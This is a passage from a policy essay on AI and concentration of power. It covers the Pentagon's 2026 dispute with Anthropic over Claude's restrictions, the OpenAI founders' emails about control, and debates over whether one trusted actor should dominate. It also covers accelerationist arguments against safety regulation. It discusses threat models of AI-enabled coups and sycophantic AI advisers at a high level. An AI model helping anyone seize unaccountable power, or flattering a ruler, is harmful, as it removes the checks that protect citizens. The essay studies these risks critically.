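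Suppose instead that the risk of domestic tyranny is only 2%, and constraints halve it to 1%. Without constraints, the chance of avoiding both foreign and domestic tyranny is 78.4%. Constraints stop being worthwhile if they raise the risk of foreign tyranny by one percentage point. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation treats the two kinds of tyranny as equally bad. But it shows that anyone who puts the lead first is also judging how far to trust their own leaders.

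### Whether the holder stays accountable

A government with exclusive access to the best AI is among the actors most likely to seize unchecked power, because it already has an army, a police force and the legal right to keep secrets. Davidson and colleagues' scenario of a president who hacks his own armed forces begins with the kind of merger that Aschenbrenner predicts.

Aschenbrenner answers that American institutions already control an army capable of seizing power. But his own example of a check is a general who refuses an illegal order. He sees that automation would remove the employees who might stop a chief executive, and it could also remove the soldiers and officials who might stop a president. American institutions have lasted for centuries, but they have always had soldiers and officials who could refuse orders.

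He acknowledges that scarcely anyone has worked out what the checks and balances on a government project would be, and he notes that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. That would help, but senators would vote only once, when an official took office, and would not learn what the official later asked the AI to do. Hastings-Woodhouse offers a fuller set of safeguards, though most would operate within the executive branch.

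Aschenbrenner also hopes that allies would provide a check. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. The precedent is discouraging, because Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation in 1946 and Britain gave up its veto in 1948. An ally's veto does little to constrain a stronger partner that holds all the equipment and no longer needs the ally's help.

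It is reasonable to think that an American victory would be less likely to end in dictatorship than a victory by a one-party state, because the United States has elections, independent courts and a long tradition of individual rights. But this shows only that the danger is smaller. The American record also comes from a period when the government needed its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Anyone who says that concentrated power is safe in American hands has to explain why the government would remain accountable once it no longer needed its citizens in these ways.

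A commander can have full authority to respond to an attack without being able to retrain the army's AI in secret, so the need for a single chain of command in a crisis doesn't settle whether AI leaders should be constrained. Auditors can examine a system before the army installs it, and investigators can read the logs after the emergency, without slowing the response.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

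In 2026 the American company Anthropic and the US government went to court over limits on military AI. The Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

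The dispute became public in February, when President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. MeriTalk reports that Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company. In March the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Such a designation lets the government bar its contractors from using the company's products, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

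In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic at an early stage, on 26 March. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that on 27 August she held in a written order that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. She found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

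The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation, though it promised a quick review because Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the same two judges upheld the designation, and the third dissented.

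ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic, which trains restrictions into Claude, might alter the model to block work the department considered authorized and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why". Although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. In her dissent, reported in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson replied that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement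 of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, claiming that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). On 18 November the government opposed the request. By 20 November the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive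 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters elect the president, not the head of Anthropic, and a commander needs to know that his software won't stop working in the middle of an operation. A private company's restrictions are also a weak safeguard, since the company could drop them at any time. But the two exceptions covered the uses most worrying to anyone who fears an AI-enabled coup, because mass surveillance helps a ruler find his opponents and autonomous weapons let him do without soldiers. "All lawful purposes" protects citizens only as far as the law already restricts such uses, and the executive's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret the law. It would be better for Congress to write both limits into law.

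The dispute also weakens one defense of internal constraints. Davidson and colleagues point out that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, but this government could make refusing its terms very expensive. The majority's reasoning might also apply to a model trained to refuse illegal orders, if the department and the developer disagreed about which orders were illegal. Legislators who want military AI to obey the law may therefore have to require it explicitly, so that a supplier that builds in such refusals isn't treated as a security risk.

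### Guardrails, the Super Intelligence Force and China

President Trump made this objection in nearly its pure form in September. Axios reported in mid-September, in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, that he had rejected other guardrails. When he met the Chinese president Xi Jinping at the White House later that month, he said he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Relying on the president as the only guardrail leaves people with no protection if he is the one who abuses AI.

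On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Clayton that coordinates federal AI policy. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI in general.) According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter gives it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to send the president a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The task force will also consider whether companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Its members include Hegseth and Vice President Vance.

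Clayton has been stricter with companies than Trump's remarks might suggest. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says that developers are responsible if their products hack government or private websites, and that the government must make sure companies act on their voluntary White House accord. Mandatory incident reports would make it harder for a company's leaders to hide what their AI had done. They would do much less to restrain the government, because the task force answers to the president and his chief of staff. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force had no durable strategy authorized by Congress.

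Talks with China are relevant to the claim that rivals will never accept limits. At their September meeting, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them. These measures would be useful precautions against accidents, but they would not determine which humans are in command. Neither government has offered to let the other check how its leaders use AI.

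Bessent said the dialogue would move forward in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were to meet around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. Just before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

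## The argument that someone will dominate, so a trustworthy actor should win

Many people who want their own country to lead in AI expect some country to dominate whatever happens. The same reasoning can favour a company or a person. If AI is going to give somebody overwhelming power, then limits on the most responsible candidate only help a worse one. The argument has four premises:

1. AI will concentrate power whatever anyone does.
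2. The candidates differ in how well they would rule.
3. People can tell now which candidate is better.
4. Helping that candidate win does not make the race much more dangerous.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who rejects this reasoning, describes a camp within AI safety that believes superintelligence is inevitable and that their own side should therefore build it.

### The OpenAI emails

OpenAI began with a version of this argument. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and in OpenAI's own posts. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, Google's AI company run by Demis Hassabis, which he accused in 2016 of having a "one mind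 to rule the world philosophy".

The founders wanted to win in order to share the results. In June 2015, Altman proposed creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. But where it wasn't obvious what that meant, only five people would decide, and Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires.

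By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and his three co-founders hold three more seats. He would control the company at first, but he promised that this would "change quickly" as the board grew to about sixteen, leaving him with a quarter of the seats. However, each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk's appointees could have blocked every addition and kept him in control.

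A week later, his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected in an email that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit. They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiations had convinced them that it mattered enormously to him, and they feared he would keep it as AGI came closer. Musk worried that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman thought it foolish to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator when they could choose a different structure to prevent that.

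They had doubts about Altman too. They didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and they asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of money had made them neglect the question of control. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over.

OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and it had an interest in making Musk look power-hungry. But the founders wrote this one years before the lawsuit, and it doesn't flatter any of them. The four people involved knew each other well and all said they wanted to avoid a dictatorship, but they could not agree on whom to trust.

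### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, applies the argument to countries. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep rivals from getting the means to do the same. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually, even adversaries would be better off accepting its terms than competing.

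In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still wants democracies to be predominant in AI, but he doesn't think anyone on his own side is safe without limits. He ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that the last entry is awkward for a chief executive to write, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes it among his main warnings. Companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, but he thinks they could, for example, use their products to brainwash huge numbers of customers. He suggests that they publicly promise not to do this, stockpile military hardware, or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

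Anthropic made a similar point in the constitution it published that month, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The company instructs them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

Later in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI companies to the East India Company, which came to govern much of India. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely be entrusted with AI fully. Some of his proposals would constrain his preferred candidates quite tightly. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and governments could not use them against their own people. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to advice from an AI at least as capable as the one the government was using in the case.

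This is much more defensible than letting a trusted actor dominate and hoping for the best, but the coalition would have trouble disciplining its strongest member. It could hardly exclude the United States, where most of the leading companies are, though it could exclude a small country that used AI against its own citizens. Amodei would also leave each member with full authority over its own affairs.

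### Whether anyone has to dominate

There are good reasons to expect the AI industry to stay concentrated. Training a leading model is very expensive, and a company with more customers can spread the cost over all of them. AI may also weaken an old reason for leaving decisions to people on the spot, which is that they know things that head office doesn't. Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* argues that not all of AI must become centralized, but concedes that the models themselves may have to be. It objects mainly to the same companies also storing users' personal data and AI memories, which would make it hard for them to leave.

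But companies can dominate an industry without ruling anyone, as the two that make most of the world's large airliners do. The argument requires one actor to end up above the law, and few of the usual reasons for expecting concentration support anything so extreme. The exception is automated AI research, which might turn a small lead into one that nobody could overcome.

Altman argued in his 2015 email that somebody would develop AI. It doesn't follow that somebody will use it to dominate everyone else, or that whoever builds it first will be free of limits, though people easily slide from the first claim to the others. Believing that domination is inevitable can also make it more likely, because it gives leaders a reason to race and to refuse limits.

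### Whether secure power would improve a ruler

Most people who make this argument look for an exceptionally good candidate, but Seth Herd thinks an ordinary one would probably be good enough. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he argues that competition for power has historically made people worse, and that power nobody could threaten would make most of them better.

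He attributes the cruelty of past rulers largely to three conditions that an obedient superintelligence would remove:

- **Fear.** A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured and killed. A ruler with a superintelligence and no rivals would be completely safe.
- **Scarcity.** Russian nobles squeezed their serfs because freeing them would have meant poverty. A ruler with limitless AI labour could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself.
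- **Ignorance.** A Soviet regional chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd thinks famines from mismanagement have killed at least ten times as many people under dictatorships as malice has. A capable AI would tell its ruler the truth.

Herd adds that people change a great deal with their circumstances. He argues that a ruler who began with slightly more goodwill than ill will would have centuries to reflect, with an honest AI to advise him and critics he had no reason to fear. The ruler might insist on a festival in his own honour, but he would probably rather be remembered as a hero than as a villain. Herd puts the probability of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and of a horrible one at 1–10%, depending on who takes control.

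He acknowledges that these numbers have little support, since the psychological literature backs him only indirectly and everything he knows about Russian serfdom comes from asking AI models. He also thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, that democratic direction of the group would be better still, and that slowing down or pausing would be better than any of these, if achievable.

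The estimate is also sensitive to how people reach the top. Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people wish ill to most others, but he accepts that such people are overrepresented among the powerful. If they are 1% of the population and ten times as likely as anyone else to win, they make up about 9% of winners. If they are fifty times as likely, they make up about a third. The higher multiples aren't absurd, because a person gains secure power only by winning a ruthless contest for it.

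Cousin_it, Herd's opponent in the debate, replies that people fare worse the less power they have over their ruler. His best example is Leopold II, who treated Belgians well as their king while treating the Congolese horribly as the personal owner of the Congo. A difference in character can't explain this, since the ruler was the same man, but he had to deal with a parliament in Belgium and with nobody in the Congo.

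Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need to exploit anybody. Cousin_it points out that being useless to a ruler can be worse than being useful. The early United States had little need for Native Americans' labour, and it drove them off their land. Herd replies that the United States wanted the land. Cousin_it then supposes a ruler so rich that he wants neither labour nor land, and asks why he should keep the people who already exist when he could create others he liked better. Herd hasn't answered this fully, because goodwill towards people in general may not protect the people alive now.

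Cousin_it also cites British India, where famines killed many millions, and says that they stopped when India became independent. This is slightly oversimplified, since India came close to famine in the 1960s and malnutrition remained common. But independent India has had no famine comparable to the Bengal famine of 1943, and the economist Amartya Sen argued that elections and a free press prevent such disasters. They do this partly by informing the government, which an AI could also do. But they also give the government a reason to act on the information, and under a secure ruler that reason would have to come from his own conscience.

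The ruler might not hear the truth, either. Rulers have always liked advisers who agree with them, and cousin_it notes that the US government had just demanded that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government. Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter its ruler only if he asked it to, and that he would remember having asked. That seems too hopeful, because many people arrange to hear pleasant things and still come to believe them. Herd concedes in a footnote that people avoid those who raise difficult questions, and that a ruler might well order his AI to be sycophantic.

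A critic of Herd's side of the debate doubts that comfort leads to moral progress. People often grow through hardship, and many turn to self-improvement only when they can no longer distract themselves. A ruler with a superintelligence could have better distractions than anyone in history. The critic imagines giving the same power to a three-year-old, who would never face a challenge unless he asked for one. The child would be unlikely to grow into the best version of himself, and it isn't clear that an adult would do much better.

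Herd relies on the ruler having plenty of time. If the ruler had a one-in-10,000 chance each day of asking his AI to help him become wiser, he would have about a 97% chance of doing so within a century. But he might do something irreversible first, such as altering his mind so that he never doubted himself again. If that were equally likely on any day, his chance of choosing wisdom first would be 50%, however long he lived. Herd lists a permanent refusal to learn among the risks, but thinks it unlikely.

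Another critic objects that Herd has shown only that powerful people hurt others when they gain from it, which is what most people mean by a bad person. Herd replies that his ruler would have nothing to gain. He may be right that such a ruler would be kinder than Leopold, but his only support is a theory about a situation nobody has ever been in. There is evidence from many centuries and continents that unaccountable rulers behave badly.

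### Choosing a candidate

Candidates for power differ, and most people would rather live under a constitutional democracy than a one-party state, and under some company heads rather than others. But it is much harder to predict which of them would still behave well with unlimited power. The current leaders of AI companies didn't get their positions by passing a test of this. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said there was "a certain randomness" to who ended up running these companies, and that power had become concentrated in them "almost by accident".

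If Herd is right, it also matters less who wins. Suppose one candidate has a 95% chance of turning out well and another has a 90% chance. Making the better candidate ten percentage points more likely to win would raise the chance of a good outcome by only half a percentage point, which would justify very little extra danger from racing. The case for backing a candidate is strongest if some rulers would be far worse than others, but then backing the wrong one would also do far more harm.

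A rough calculation shows how quickly the benefit of backing the good candidate shrinks when supporters may misjudge who that is. Suppose a world under a good ruler is worth 1, one under a bad ruler 0.5, and a catastrophe 0. Two candidates, one good and one bad, have equal chances of winning, and the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Supporters can raise their chosen candidate's chance to 60%. If they always choose the good one, their support is worthwhile as long as it raises the risk of catastrophe to no more than about 15.6%. If they choose correctly only 70% of the time, the limit falls to about 12.3%. If they choose correctly only half the time, they should accept no additional risk.

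The history of the industry suggests that the extra risk is real. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they distrusted Google. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each new company could claim to be a better candidate than the existing ones, and each added a competitor to the race. They may also have spread safety research and made it harder for any one company to dominate, but those benefits would come from having several companies rather than from the right one winning.

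In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. A coalition of democracies faces the same problem on a larger scale, since China might respond by speeding up or by sabotaging the coalition's projects.

### The One Ring

In *The Lord of the Rings*, the One Ring lets its owner dominate the world but corrupts whoever uses it, and some of the wisest characters refuse to take it. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, compares the Ring to a single project that gets far enough ahead in AI to overpower everybody else. He wrote the essay a few months after *Situational Awareness* and made it one-sided because he thought people were discussing such projects without facing what was wrong with them.

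One of Cotton-Barratt's objections applies even if the winner rules well. A project that gained such power would abruptly leave every other country, organization and person at its mercy. He compares them to slaves of a kind master, who lack something important however well he treats them. Herd's argument is about how the ruler would behave, not whether anyone agreed to be ruled, so it doesn't answer this objection.

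Cotton-Barratt's explanation of why power corrupts is nearly the opposite of Herd's. He thinks people mostly behave well partly because they live among others of roughly equal power, whom they need and who influence them. A dominant ruler no longer faces this pressure. The security that Herd expects to free people from fear would also let them ignore what anybody thinks. An organization about to become dominant will also attract people who want power, so even a well-chosen founder may not stay in charge.

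Having a few projects would ease the problem, though they might collude. An international coalition would be better than one country, but it would need the consent of citizens, which is hard to get if AI is advancing very fast. Cotton-Barratt would trust the builders of a dominant project more if they understood what was bad about it, but he doesn't conclude that nobody should ever build one.

The main alternative to choosing a winner is to limit everyone, which would benefit almost everyone, including most of the powerful. Suppose a leader values ruling the world at 100, a secure and wealthy life under mutual limits at 90, and life under a rival's rule at 30. The limits are better for her unless her chance of winning is above about 86% ((90 − 30) ÷ (100 − 30)), and at most one leader can have odds that good. Herd's own remark that nobody could enjoy many galaxies alone strengthens the case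 for limits, because it implies that sole rule is worth little more than a generous share.

The one leader who might do better without limits is also the one whose agreement matters most. Others may refuse because they overestimate their chances of winning, or because they care more about ruling than living well. A trustworthy candidate has the least reason to object, since the limits mostly forbid things she says she would never do.

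### How far promises bind

Anyone who backs one actor to win has to rely partly on that actor's promises. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports.

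Defenders of the change can say that a lone pause would give the lead to a less careful company. Amodei also gives a more practical defence of flexible rules in a footnote to *Policy on the AI Exponential*. When a company fixes a list of safety requirements years ahead, he writes, unimportant ones can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. He says Anthropic has seen this repeatedly with its own policy.

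Both defences reasonably explain why the promise changed, but neither gives anyone a reason to rely on the next one. The company was free to drop its pledge when competition made it hard to keep, which is when the public most needed it. The new condition may also seldom apply, because Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Anthropic's favour, it postponed a major training run in November 2026 although no pledge required it to. Good intentions can evidently lead a company to hold back without binding rules, but outsiders have no way to insist that it does.

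President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These are the right kind of measures for catching an executive who misuses AI, provided the auditor can see how executives use it. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

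Its supporters can point out that six rivals agreed to common steps within weeks, while Congress had passed nothing comparable. A public promise also gives employees, journalists and investors something to hold a company to, and it could later be written into law. But this argument involves trusting a company that has automated its research and is close to dominating everyone else, and those pressures would be weakest there because such a company would have less need of its staff and reputation.

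Promises are more reliable when someone else has the power to enforce them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint members of the company's board, is an attempt at this, and Amodei wants the industry to find structures that go further. But Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of its shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, whereas shareholders could not vote to change a law.

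## The accelerationist objection and its use against safety regulation

Laws bind companies more firmly than promises do, but accelerationists think safety laws would make the biggest AI companies harder to challenge. They see licences, audits and legal liability as costs that large companies can afford and small ones can't. They also fear a few people controlling AI, but their remedy is to let everyone build and publish it as fast as possible, so that nobody stays ahead for long.

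### Fast, open competition as a check on power

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote the movement's best-known statement, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023. He argued that markets discipline companies because customers can leave, and he counted regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels among the enemies of progress. In an essay a few months earlier, he had compared campaigns for AI safety to Prohibition, when sincere "Baptists" wanted to ban alcohol and "bootleggers" wanted to profit from the ban. He thought the bootleggers usually get the law they want. He wrote that big AI companies should be free to build as fast as they can but should not get a government-protected cartel.

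On this view, competition limits AI companies' power as well as their prices. If a chief executive censors answers or cuts off a critic, customers can switch to a rival. Those who use an open-weight model have a copy that nobody can take back. Fast progress also helps, because a lead gives power only while it lasts. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 Mozilla estimate that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. A regulator, by contrast, has no competitors, and every company has to satisfy it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, therefore considers government restrictions on open models a greater risk than the models themselves.

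Many people outside venture capital now make this argument. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that when a massive company asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whom the regulation would benefit. That October, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators at the expense of startups. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator in November that people who wanted regulatory capture were scaring everyone so that open models would be regulated out of existence. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had similarly argued in May that robots should be open and cheap so that a few large companies wouldn't dominate robotics with systems nobody else could inspect.

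In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay on AI. The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) quotes him as calling it "inherently problematic" to think that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe. He argues that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be aligned with everyone's, and PPC Land reports his conclusion that safety depends on distributing AI widely. This is a good argument against one AI that rules everybody, but it does much less to show that many powerful AIs would be safe. Platformer objects that Zuckerberg redefines AI safety as a question of who has power, when it is also a question of whether people can control the systems at all.

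Open weights also give more people the model, but not the computers needed to run it at scale. A company with a million chips can run roughly a million times as much AI as someone with one chip, even if both have the same model. And a customer who can switch providers still can't find out what an executive is doing with a model the company hasn't released. Competition matters a great deal because it makes it less likely that one company will dominate, but it can't replace internal constraints.

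### How rules can protect large companies

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because they can use it to keep competitors out. The simplest barrier is a fixed cost. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year for auditors, lawyers and paperwork. That is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 50% for one with $10 million. The small company may close, sell itself or never start. The large company also pays, but it could still gain overall because it has one fewer competitor.

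A revenue threshold changes this. The table shows the same cost under a law that binds everyone and under one that binds only companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Cost if the law binds everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0 |
| $100 million | 5% | 0 |
| $500 million | 1% | 0 |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

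With the threshold, no company pays more than about 1% of its revenue. The maximum burden is the compliance cost divided by the threshold, so if compliance turned out to cost $50 million, a company just over the threshold would pay 10%. Because the duties start all at once, a company with $499 million in revenue would lose money by winning another $2 million in sales, since it would then owe $5 million. Legislators could avoid this by phasing the duties in.

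A more serious drawback is that revenue measures how much a company can pay, not how dangerous its AI is. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product on sale would be exempt, even if its model were strong enough to help with a coup. Anyone worried about AI leaders would want a second trigger, such as the developer's spending on computing.

There is some evidence that rules that cost every firm money can help the largest firms, at least for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018 and covers businesses of all sizes. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors but tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

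Thresholds do nothing about another kind of capture, in which officials come to see an industry as its leading companies see it. They could make it worse, because if a law covers only five companies, the officials who enforce it will spend their careers dealing with those five.

Companies may also ask for laws that protect them directly. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from the state's safety act, would shield developers of the largest models from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. The conditions include publishing a safety protocol, which costs far less than paying for a disaster. A startup with a smaller model would not get this protection.

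### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 set the pattern for the later disputes. The 2024 bill would have required developers of very large models to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen's firm and many startup founders opposed it. Opponents said it would drive startups out of California and kill open-source AI.

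The bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, so a startup with $10 million could not have built one. Opponents had a better argument about indirect effects, because the original developer could have remained responsible for a model after somebody else modified it cheaply. A company facing that risk might have stopped publishing its largest models, and startups that built on them would have lost free access to new ones. That loss would have been real, though it would have resulted from holding large companies responsible for what they release.

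OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047, which is evidence against the claim that it was a plot to entrench the leading companies. Anthropic judged, after amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it ignored smaller models that might prove just as dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of the objection that it would crush small developers.

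The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reports that he appealed directly to the major AI companies this time, and that Anthropic backed the bill while OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it. Those negotiations are a better place to look for regulatory capture than SB 1047. But SB 53 also began work on a public computing cluster, as Fortune (2025) reported. The cluster could reduce what is often a small developer's largest expense, so a safety law can evidently include a measure that spreads AI capability.

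### The push to override state laws

Industry groups and the Trump administration have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws with federal rules (preemption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also failed. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that Sacks blamed "50 different state regulatory regimes" for threatening innovation when the White House asked Congress for a national law in March 2026.

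Complying with fifty sets of state rules is harder for a small company than for a large one, which can keep lawyers in every state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI across the economy. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and doesn't measure what small developers spend on compliance.

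Colorado's 2024 AI law fits the industry's complaint best, because it applied not just to developers but also to ordinary businesses that used AI for decisions such as hiring. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and the state replaced it with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

Congress's main proposals would do less for such businesses. A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. A startup that bought access to a model and sold a medical chatbot would still have faced most of the fifty states' rules. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of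 their training data. That law has no exemption for small developers, so they would have gained something. But the draft would also have brought the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, and the heaviest duties in those laws fall on large companies.

The draft would have required large companies, those with more than $500 million in revenue, to admit licensed auditors twice a year or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These rules would have been stronger than any state's, but they would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

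Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, applies only to developers whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train. It would stop states from adding their own requirements for AI developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed making the federal requirements a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported at the start of December that she might go ahead without Obernolte.

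Preemption is an odd remedy for someone worried about concentrated power, because it moves authority from fifty governments to one. Its supporters can fairly answer that California's laws reach any company whose models Californians can use, so one state in effect regulates the whole country. That is a good reason for Congress to act, but a much weaker one for the president to override state laws alone. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to abolish state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

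### The political committees

The same dispute drew a lot of money into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants a single, light national framework, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which wants stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta planned to spend $65 million of its own on state contests.

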